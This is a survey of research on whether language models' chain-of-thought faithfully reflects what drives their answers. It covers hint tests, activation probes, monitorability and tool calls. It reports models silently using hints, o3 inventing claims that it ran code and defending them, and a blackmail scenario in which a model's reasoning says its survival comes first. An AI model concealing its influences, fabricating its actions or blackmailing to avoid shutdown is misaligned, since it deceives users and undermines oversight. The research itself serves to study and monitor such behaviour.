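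This result fits the account of layers. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer, and the longest sequence of dependent steps stays as short as before. Extra positions help when the work divides into parts that the network can do in parallel, such as checking many triples of numbers, but they can't replace written results when each stage depends on the previous one.

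Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models on incorrect steps. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, before the solution. A* follows fixed rules, so software can check whether a trace is valid. Models trained only on correct traces sometimes produced an invalid trace followed by a correct path. The group then trained models on examples that paired each maze with another maze's trace. These models did about as well as those trained on the right traces, and better on some unfamiliar types of maze.

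Bhambri and colleagues, from the same group, found something similar for question answering in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025). They trained small models on intermediate steps that software could check, and found that correct steps were a poor predictor of a correct final answer.

These are good counterexamples to the idea that a model must be following its steps if it writes them and then gets the answer right, but they are weaker evidence about the reasoning models people use. Stechly and colleagues taught their models to imitate a fixed format, and nothing in the training favoured traces that helped. Reinforcement learning works differently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a reasoning model's chain of thought as a latent variable, an intermediate quantity that training shapes through what it contributes to the final output. If a model starts from ordinary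 written reasoning and training reinforces whatever leads to right answers, this somewhat favours keeping words in their usual sense, but it doesn't discourage words that do nothing unless training also penalises length.

### When particular steps matter

Deleting a step may not show whether it matters, because the model may write the same thing again in the next line. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. They stopped a reasoning model just before a given sentence, had it write a new sentence and continue to a final answer, and repeated this 100 times. They then compared the answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence, counting only replacements that differed from it in meaning. A sentence is important on this measure if the answers change a lot without it.

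In one example, the model has to determine how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model was going to answer 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal. That gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. Most continuations from before that sentence ended in the wrong answer, while most from after it ended in the right one.

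Across problems, the sentences with the largest effects tended to set out a plan or go back on an earlier step. Sentences that carried out a calculation had smaller effects, though the answer may still depend on them. The measure identifies the points where a run could have gone another way. Once the plan is to convert 66666 to decimal, nearly every run will do the same calculation, so resampling that sentence changes little.

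Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of the words in later sentences changed. This showed which steps drew on which earlier ones. The links often followed the logic of the problem, which would be unlikely if the text were a private code or mere padding.

Activation patching provides some evidence too. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025), Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two small models school mathematics problems, with and without worked steps. They broke the activations down into simpler components and copied a few of these from the runs with steps into the runs without. This made the answer more probable in the model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. So in the larger model, the worked steps had produced something in the activations that helped with the answer even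 when the steps were absent. Both models were tiny by current standards and neither was trained as a reasoning model, so this is little more than a hint about how written steps work.

### Answers that are readable before the first step

A written step can affect the answer only if the answer is not already settled. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's final answer in its activations before the model had written a word. The five models they tested had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions, but not as reasoning models. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

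Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon. They averaged these activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers predicted the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the model's activation at the colon pointed in that direction. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

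Cox and colleagues also changed the written steps in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one version, they replaced the steps with an ellipsis. In the other, they had GPT-5 alter them slightly to imply the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | AUC before the first step | Answers changed, steps removed | Answers changed, steps falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
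| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe predicted the model's answers to questions about anachronisms and social acceptability almost perfectly before the model had written anything. It did worst on logical deduction, where written steps also tended to help most. The steps raised the largest model's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6% but barely changed its accuracy on anachronisms. We would expect this pattern if the models worked out some answers while reading the question and others while writing.

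Cox and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models often decide before they reason. But the row for anachronisms shows that written steps can still change an answer the model already has. These answers were the most predictable of all and hardly changed when the steps were missing, yet false steps overturned more than half of them.

### Recall, reasoning and forecasting

The best evidence on large reasoning models comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One is a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The other is GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

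The researchers cut off each chain of thought at various points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. The first was a probe that combined activations from the whole text up to the cut, since probes on a single position did little better than chance. The second, forced answering, made the model choose an option immediately. The third was a monitor, another language model that read the text so far and either named the answer the text pointed to or reported that there wasn't one yet.

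On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the text to become accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain. A difference near 0 means the answer emerged in the activations and in the text at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions that model's text lagged behind its activations.

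Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when a model keeps writing as though it were still working out an answer that is already readable in its activations. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". A probe of its activations gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% from the beginning, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

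Model size also mattered. On MMLU, the probe could decode the answer early in the chain of the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In a version with 1.5 billion, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Presumably the larger model had the facts stored in its parameters and the smaller one had to piece an answer together.

Changes of mind in the text were at least partly genuine. Boppana and colleagues found about 0.020 moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per step in MMLU responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, compared with 0.045 in the other responses. But they couldn't establish whether the written changes or the shifts in the probe came first. Written reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe in DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, but tended to precede them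 in gpt-oss-120b. The patterns also varied with the length of text the researchers examined.

Forecasting is a counterexample to the idea that written steps matter for hard questions and not for easy ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events from a set of articles. They gave the model an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer straight away, and compared these answers with the ones it gave after reasoning normally. They ran each version ten times per question.

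The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer for 67% of questions on the main test set, and for 64% and 56% on two sets of questions unlike those in training. The model stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set and by less on the others. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

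These questions were hard, and the model got many of them wrong. But if the articles don't contain the crucial fact, the model may have nothing to derive, and thinking for longer won't supply that fact. Written steps seem to matter most when a problem has intermediate results that the model can work out and then use. Many hard questions in science and mathematics have such results, but other questions are hard for different reasons.

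### Why a readable answer isn't yet a decision

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. Forced answering shows which answer the model would give if it had to stop reasoning at that point. This is good evidence that the model leans toward an answer, but it doesn't show whether that leaning determines the final one. A doctor may suspect a diagnosis as soon as a patient walks in, and she may usually be right. Someone who knew her first suspicions could predict most of her diagnoses, but that wouldn't show that she ignores the test results.

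DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer while working through a multiple-choice question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe predicted one option from the start, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the choices. Then the model wrote that the line followed the rules of Python 2, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Someone who stopped the run at 90% would have recorded an answer that the model later abandoned.

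When Cox and colleagues converted their probes' directions into the words they made most probable, they often got general terms such as "impossible" and "unacceptable". They suggest that the probes detect concepts like implausibility, from which the answer follows in context. If so, the model starts writing with something more like an impression of the sentence about Kylian Mbappé or the iPhone on Iwo Jima than a choice between options A and B. Such an impression can be enough to determine the answer, but it isn't necessarily.

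Steering gets closer to the issue than a probe can. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of their direction to the activations in one layer:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers tried this on questions the model had answered correctly, and at the right strength it reversed more than half of the answers. A model answering at random would also get half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so they compared this with pushes of the same size in random directions. Those had less effect, especially in the larger models, so the direction does influence the answer.

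Under steering, a model's written steps sometimes supported its answer and sometimes contradicted it. Asked whether telling on people is appropriate, one model described it as whistleblowing and approved. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues argue that responses like the second show the answer bypassing the written reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 responses that steering had reversed, 108 both invented facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general confusion. Another 47 only invented facts to support the new answer, and 40 only drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true statements.

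The larger problem is that Cox and colleagues changed the model's activations at every token it wrote, including the answer. Changing them only at the answer would be enough to make a model contradict itself about limes. To show that an early verdict determines the answer, researchers would have to change the activations only before the first step and see whether the answer still changed.

Cox and colleagues also tried their method on a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe worked less well than on the other models, except on anachronisms, where its AUC was still above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering changed the answers hardly more than steering in a random direction did. This result fits Cox and colleagues' suspicion that reasoning models depend more on what they write, but the method may also just not suit this model.

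One way to test how much the later steps add is to stop the reasoning early. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached a set level of confidence, and used the probe's answer. On MMLU, a 95% threshold kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold kept the same share of accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. So even on hard questions, about half of the text came after the point where stopping would have lowered accuracy only slightly. Some of that text may have been checking, which seldom changes an answer but is useful when it does.

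### How much models can do without writing

How much the written steps contribute depends on how much a model can do in a single forward pass, and that is growing. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured tasks by how long they take people, and estimated the length at which a model that writes no reasoning succeeds half the time. They found that this length has doubled roughly every year, and is about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5. But the equivalent length for models that do write their reasoning has grown about twice as fast since GPT-4.

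In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what drives this ability. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. One important factor was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this correlation.

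A plausible reason that language models can do some steps without writing them out is that human writers leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. To predict the number after "68 million people in 550,000 square kilometres, or about", a network has to do the division without any written working to copy. The better it gets at predicting text like this, the more such steps it must be able to do in its layers.

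OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Looping loosens the restriction that made writing necessary, because a result from a late layer can return to an earlier one as an activation containing thousands of numbers, without first becoming a word.

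Инк reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to get the same result, which is a drawback for a company that handles millions of requests.

OpenAI expects models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. It bases this partly on a second measure, how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, and calls both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out steps may still write them, and may still use them.

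As models improve, they tend to do more of the work on a given problem in their activations and less in the text. An earlier model might have to write out a division that a later model can do while computing its next word. But people also give better models longer problems, and estimates by Ward and colleagues suggest that the range of tasks models can do only with written steps has been growing too. The same written steps could be an essential part of the computation in one model and optional commentary in its successor.

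## Whether the written steps report what moved the answer

Suppose that before an exam, a student finds a note on her desk that says the answer to question 5 is C. She writes a page of working and answers C. The working may have helped her reach that answer, and every line may be true, but the examiner who reads it won't find out about the note.

Researchers who ask whether a chain of thought is faithful may be asking whether the text influenced the answer, whether it mentions a particular influence on the answer, such as the note, or whether it leaves out anything important. They try to answer the first question with experiments that remove or replace written steps. Answering the third would take a complete list of the influences on the answer, which nobody has for a large model. Most well-known faithfulness scores concern a single influence that the researchers planted.

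### The hint test

The usual test works much like the note on the desk.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

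If the hint changes 40 of 100 answers, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the score is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected their answers.

This assumes that the hint caused every switch. But software draws each token at random, so a model may answer differently when it gets exactly the same question twice. Suppose the researchers repeat the 100 questions without a hint, and 4 answers move to the option the hint would have named. Then the hint probably caused only about 36 of the 40 switches, and a chain of thought that switched by chance had no influence to report. The corrected score is

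mentions / (switches with the hint − switches without it) = 10 / (40 − 4) ≈ 28%

The correction is small here, but it grows as the hint gets weaker. If 20 answers had changed without a hint, the same ten mentions would give a score of 50%. The correction assumes that none of the answers that changed by chance came with a mention of the hint. It works only for the group, because nobody can say which 4 of the 40 answers would have changed anyway.

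In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) accounted for chance by asking each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept only the questions where the hint increased the frequency of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points.

### Early results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They built a bias into the prompt, for instance by making A the right answer in every worked example. The bias changed the models' answers, but their explanations rarely mentioned it.

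The same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the question. They cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or added mistakes. This tests whether the written reasoning influences the answer, rather than whether it mentions what influenced the answer. The effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks.

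The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes a good objection to testing faithfulness by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning. A model that ignores a planted mistake may already have the right answer. Suppose a machine takes over your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you say "French", you count as unfaithful, because your answer doesn't follow from what the machine made you say.

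Both 2023 studies predate today's reasoning models. The best-known figures for reasoning models come from a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic summarises in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). On average across several types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For hints claiming that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

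The chains of thought that didn't mention a hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that did, which suggests the models didn't omit the hints for brevity.

Chen and colleagues also tried to raise the score by rewarding Claude for correct answers to harder mathematics and programming problems, which should make it rely more on its written reasoning. The score rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The reward depended only on the answer and, as we should expect, the models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time but mentioned them less than 2% of the time in most of the test settings.

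Anthropic points out that the questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought. On a harder task, a model might have to write down what it relies on in order to use it. This seriously limits what the 25% and 39% figures show, because a model can use a hint that names the answer without working anything out.

### Later tests

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives. Reasoning models therefore don't always score low.

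In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases with text hints. Their scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably score higher.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic one. Young suggests three possible reasons: the hints were more explicit, the online service may have been running an updated version of the model, and the judge used a broader definition of a mention. Young compared each hinted answer with a single unhinted one. The settings kept randomness low, but without repeated runs we can't estimate how many answers would have changed even if no hint had been given.

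In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. So even when the written reasoning mentions an influence, someone who reads only the answer may not learn about it.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that 11 leading models mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials. This isn't comparable with the 25% for Claude, because it includes trials where the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of replies. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so a model could find it by processing the same text again, and its reply doesn't show how the hint affected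 the original answer.

Mehta also told the models to report any hints they found. They always did so in the main experiment, but they also reported a hint on 68.2% of control questions with no hint. So we can't be sure whether a hint influenced an answer just from whether the model mentions one.

Influences on a working agent often come from sources other than a hint in the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They included information about the user's leanings in either the user's message or a tool's output. Sometimes the information was a plain summary, and sometimes the model had to infer the leanings from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

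They counted a chain of thought as reporting the influence only if it recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user. The share of all answers that follow the user's preference without such a record is

unreported following = share that follow × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 30% of those record the decision, then 35% of all answers (0.5 × 0.7) follow the preference without recording the decision. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, although the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference.

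Some answers may also have agreed with the user by chance, since every question had two sides and the answers, pooled across the models, followed the user's preference 43% to 58% of the time in each condition. If tool results affect the answers less, more of the agreement in those cases is coincidence, and the score falls even though there is less to report. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the same model took no firm position without the cue. Coincidence is therefore less likely to explain gaps as large as 77 points, though it could account for part of them.

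### What counts as a mention

A person or a program has to decide whether each chain of thought mentions the hint, and the score depends heavily on how they decide. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a score of 74.4%. The score rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the cases that the search had missed. In the third method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer, and the score was 69.7%.

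The averages hide much larger disagreements about particular hints.

| What the hint said | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| This is the answer, in a hidden-looking tag | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
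| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

With the professor hint, the search and panel found a mention in 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, while the reverse happened twice. The models' ranking also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

Neither method is necessarily wrong. Suppose a model writes "The professor thinks it's C, but let me check", and then argues for C on other grounds. It mentions the professor but presents the answer as independent of the professor's opinion. If the hint changed the answer, a reader would be misled about why the model chose C. The stricter standard therefore seems closer to what a reader wants to know, but it is harder to apply. A single percentage means little unless we know which standard it reflects, and differences between studies may mostly reflect differences between their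 judges.

### Influences nobody planted as hints

Ordinary features of a prompt can have the same kind of effect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest which features of job, loan and university applications might affect decisions. They then added or removed each feature to see whether the decisions of seven models changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debt as too high for his income when it rejected him, but found that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt when it approved him. It did not give religion as a reason in either case.

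Across 2,500 applications, Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. To rule out chance, the researchers compared changes in both directions. If the sentence about religion had no effect, decisions should change from rejection to approval about as often as the reverse. The imbalance they found is good evidence that religion affected the decisions overall, but it can't show that religion affected the decision for any one applicant. The two opposite verdicts on the same debt may therefore have been due to chance.

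In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions that should have opposite answers, without adding anything to the prompts. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, often by comparing hemispheres. It also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

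The researchers counted a pair only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched its general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met both conditions for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on.

These rates are less reassuring than they look next to the hint scores, because the two measure different things. Chen and colleagues' 25% is a share of the answers that a hint had changed, while the 0.04% is a share of all question pairs, most of which were easy for the model. The low rates do show that reasoning models rarely contradict themselves in this systematic way on simple comparisons.

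Another possible, more innocent explanation for the contradictions is that the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons from those facts in the normal way. The researchers think this doesn't fully explain the contradictions, partly because models sometimes kept the same facts across runs of one version and altered them in the other, and because probes could detect some of the lean before the first written step. Even if it did, the text would still leave out something that changed the answer.

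### Hints that work through the steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any written explanation has to leave out most of what a network computes. They took chains of thought that had failed the test and replaced each with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. Where the answer changed, the written steps had influenced it even though they never mentioned the hint.

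They then measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written steps. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the hinted answer.

direct effect = p(question with hint, original steps) − p(question, original steps)

indirect effect = p(question, steps written after seeing the hint) − p(question, original steps)

Suppose p is 0.10 when there is no hint. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the original steps raises p to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Leaving the hint out but using the steps the model wrote after seeing the hint raises p from 0.10 to 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25.

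Zaman and Srivastava found that hints from a professor had an indirect effect on the answer, through the written steps, in all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. Hints in a metadata tag, which gives the answer away, mainly affected the answer directly. Hints given as a pattern of black squares marking the right option acted mostly through the steps.

They used a language model to pick out the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint, but when they checked its work, it had found only 31% of the real mentions. Some of the "unmentioned" hints may have been in the text. They repeated the ellipsis test on chains of thought with no hint words at all and got the same result, so the missed mentions are less of a concern for that finding than for the indirect effects.

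Macar and colleagues provide independent support from 40 hand-picked chains of thought in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of each into a prompt that had no hint, let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they copied more of the text, with no single sentence responsible. The word "wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

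They call this nudged reasoning. At each point a model could recall one fact or another, or go back and check a step or not, and the hint slightly changes the odds. A post on the same experiments, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that models leave out the hint because training rewards sentences that help to reach a right answer, and a sentence that names the hint seldom does, so we shouldn't look for a motive. The post also reports informal tests in which stronger models often agreed with the nudged reasoning when they read it, although they could answer the same question correctly on their own.

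So a hint that the written steps never mention can still affect the answer through them. But this doesn't show that the steps are the model's real grounds for its answer. If someone decided on C and then made up a one-sided argument for it, that argument would also make a reader more likely to choose C. We would therefore see an indirect effect whether the steps were honest but slanted reasoning or a persuasive rationalisation.

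Zaman and Srivastava also let models try repeatedly. With the professor hint, one small model had a probability of nearly 0.9 of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the omissions are largely a matter of incompleteness. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, since a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of attempts would reach it:

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

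It does show that the model can describe the influence. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made almost no difference for the small models, so those omissions probably have another explanation.

A chain of thought can also contain a reason that has very little effect on what the model does. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model acting as an agent can blackmail someone to protect itself. Some chains of thought contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed these sentences and regenerated the text until nothing similar appeared, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

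They suggest that the talk of survival is a rationalisation and does not drive the blackmail. This is right about the sentences, but it goes too far if it also means that a survival motive plays no part. The prompt still described the threat to the model after the sentence was removed, and a tendency to avoid shutdown could act through the network's activations without appearing in the text.

### People leave things out too

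*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* challenges the expectation that a model should list everything that affected its decision, since we don't expect this of people. A woman explaining why she took a job may mention the salary and the commute but not the interviewer's friendly manner. She may not know that it mattered, and a complete list of everything that did would be too long to give.

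The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a stronger claim about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the pair they thought was best from a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

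In another study, people who had memorised word pairs including "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their own behaviour, but work out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and sincerely report it.

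This is a good reply to the claim that an omission proves a model is hiding something, but it is less good as a defence of written reasoning. A loan officer who doesn't realise that an applicant's religion affected her decision is not lying when she cites his debts, but her explanation still leaves out what the bank needs to know.

The comparison is also imperfect because the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so their explanations can't have affected the choice. A model writes its chain of thought before the answer, and that text often helps to produce the answer. The shoppers are more like Mehta's models, which were asked after answering whether a hint had influenced them.

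### What an omission shows

Suppose a model answers D to a medical question but switches to C when the prompt says a professor favours C, and its written steps never mention the professor. At least three things could have happened.

The text may accurately give some of the grounds for the answer and leave out another. Perhaps the model's working left C and D about equal, and the model chose between them because of the professor's opinion.

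The hint may instead have caused the answer without being one of the model's reasons for it. Even if a real reason for an action has to be among its causes, many causes aren't reasons. Reading "C" in the prompt may just have made sentences in favour of C more probable, as being on the right made a pair of stockings more attractive. In that case, nothing in the model treated the professor's opinion as evidence, and the model could list all its reasons without mentioning the professor.

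Or the model may have reasoned without writing its reasoning down. Its layers may have computed something like "professors are usually right about their own subject, so C", after which the model wrote a medical argument for C. The written argument would then be a justification that leaves out the reasoning that led to C.

In all three cases the answer changes and the steps don't mention the professor, so the hint test gives them the same score. Copying the steps into an unhinted prompt shows how much of the hint's influence passes through the text, but not how the text became slanted. The steps would favour C whether the answer was already fixed before the model wrote them or the hint had only made C more likely. A follow-up question like Mehta's doesn't help much either.

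Varying the source of the hint would provide some evidence. If a professor's opinion changed many more answers than a small child's, the model would be responding to the source's credibility, as someone weighing evidence would. But a model trained on text in which people tend to agree with professors could show the same pattern through association alone. Any pattern of answers could come from a network that weighs the hint or from one with a learned bias.

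Researchers therefore have to look at the activations as well. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations of five small models into simpler components, which they treat as concepts. They looked for components that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Removing these components made the answer less probable, while removing the same number of others had almost no effect. In a case study, some of the components that mattered represented concepts that the written steps never mentioned, which is direct evidence that unwritten content can help to produce an answer. But a component could contribute as a step in an inference or simply by making one option more likely, and researchers would have to trace what the later layers do with it to find out which.

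## Tool calls and deliberate control of the written reasoning

A model can write a convincing argument that leaves out what led to its answer. A tool call leaves less room for this, because an outside program acts on the text of the call. If the agent working out a population density sends 68,000,000 / 550,000 to the calculator, the calculator divides those two numbers, whatever the network computed beforehand.

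Tool calls also look more like actions than any other part of a language model's output. They can send emails and issue refunds, and people ask why an agent made a tool call much as they might ask why a person did something.

### The stages of a call

It helps to divide a tool call into five stages, because some of them leave a much better record than others.

| Stage | In the density example | What anyone can read afterwards |
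|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | Using a tool for the division at all | The call, if there is one |
| Choosing the tool | The calculator and not the search engine | The tool's name |
| Writing the arguments | 68,000,000 / 550,000 | The arguments, word for word |
| The outside program's work | The division | The result, and anything the program logs |
| Using the result | Turning 123.636 into "about 124" | Only the text that follows |

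The middle three stages are well recorded because the harness can't run a program without a name and arguments, and it has to put the result into the text before the model can continue. The first and last stages are less well recorded. If a model comes close to calling a tool and then doesn't, the text may contain no sign of it. The text also may not show how a result affected the answer. Gema and colleagues found that models were less likely to write down that they had decided to suit the user when they had learned the user's leanings from a tool.

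A model's tool calls are a far more reliable record of its tool use than what it writes about them. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Transluce, describes tests of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation it said it had done this on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and had copied the numbers into its answer. When users challenged such claims, it often defended them with more invented detail. The absence of tool calls is enough to show that these claims were false, without examining the model's activations.

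Transluce suggested that one cause may be removing old chains of thought from a conversation. A model asked where a number came from may no longer have the text in which it produced the number, so it writes a plausible account instead.

The opposite failure also happens. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed six models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Two Llama models wrote that they would call one and then hardly ever produced a valid call. The larger model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Announcing a call and making one are evidently separate abilities, even though a model does both by writing tokens.

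### Deciding whether to call

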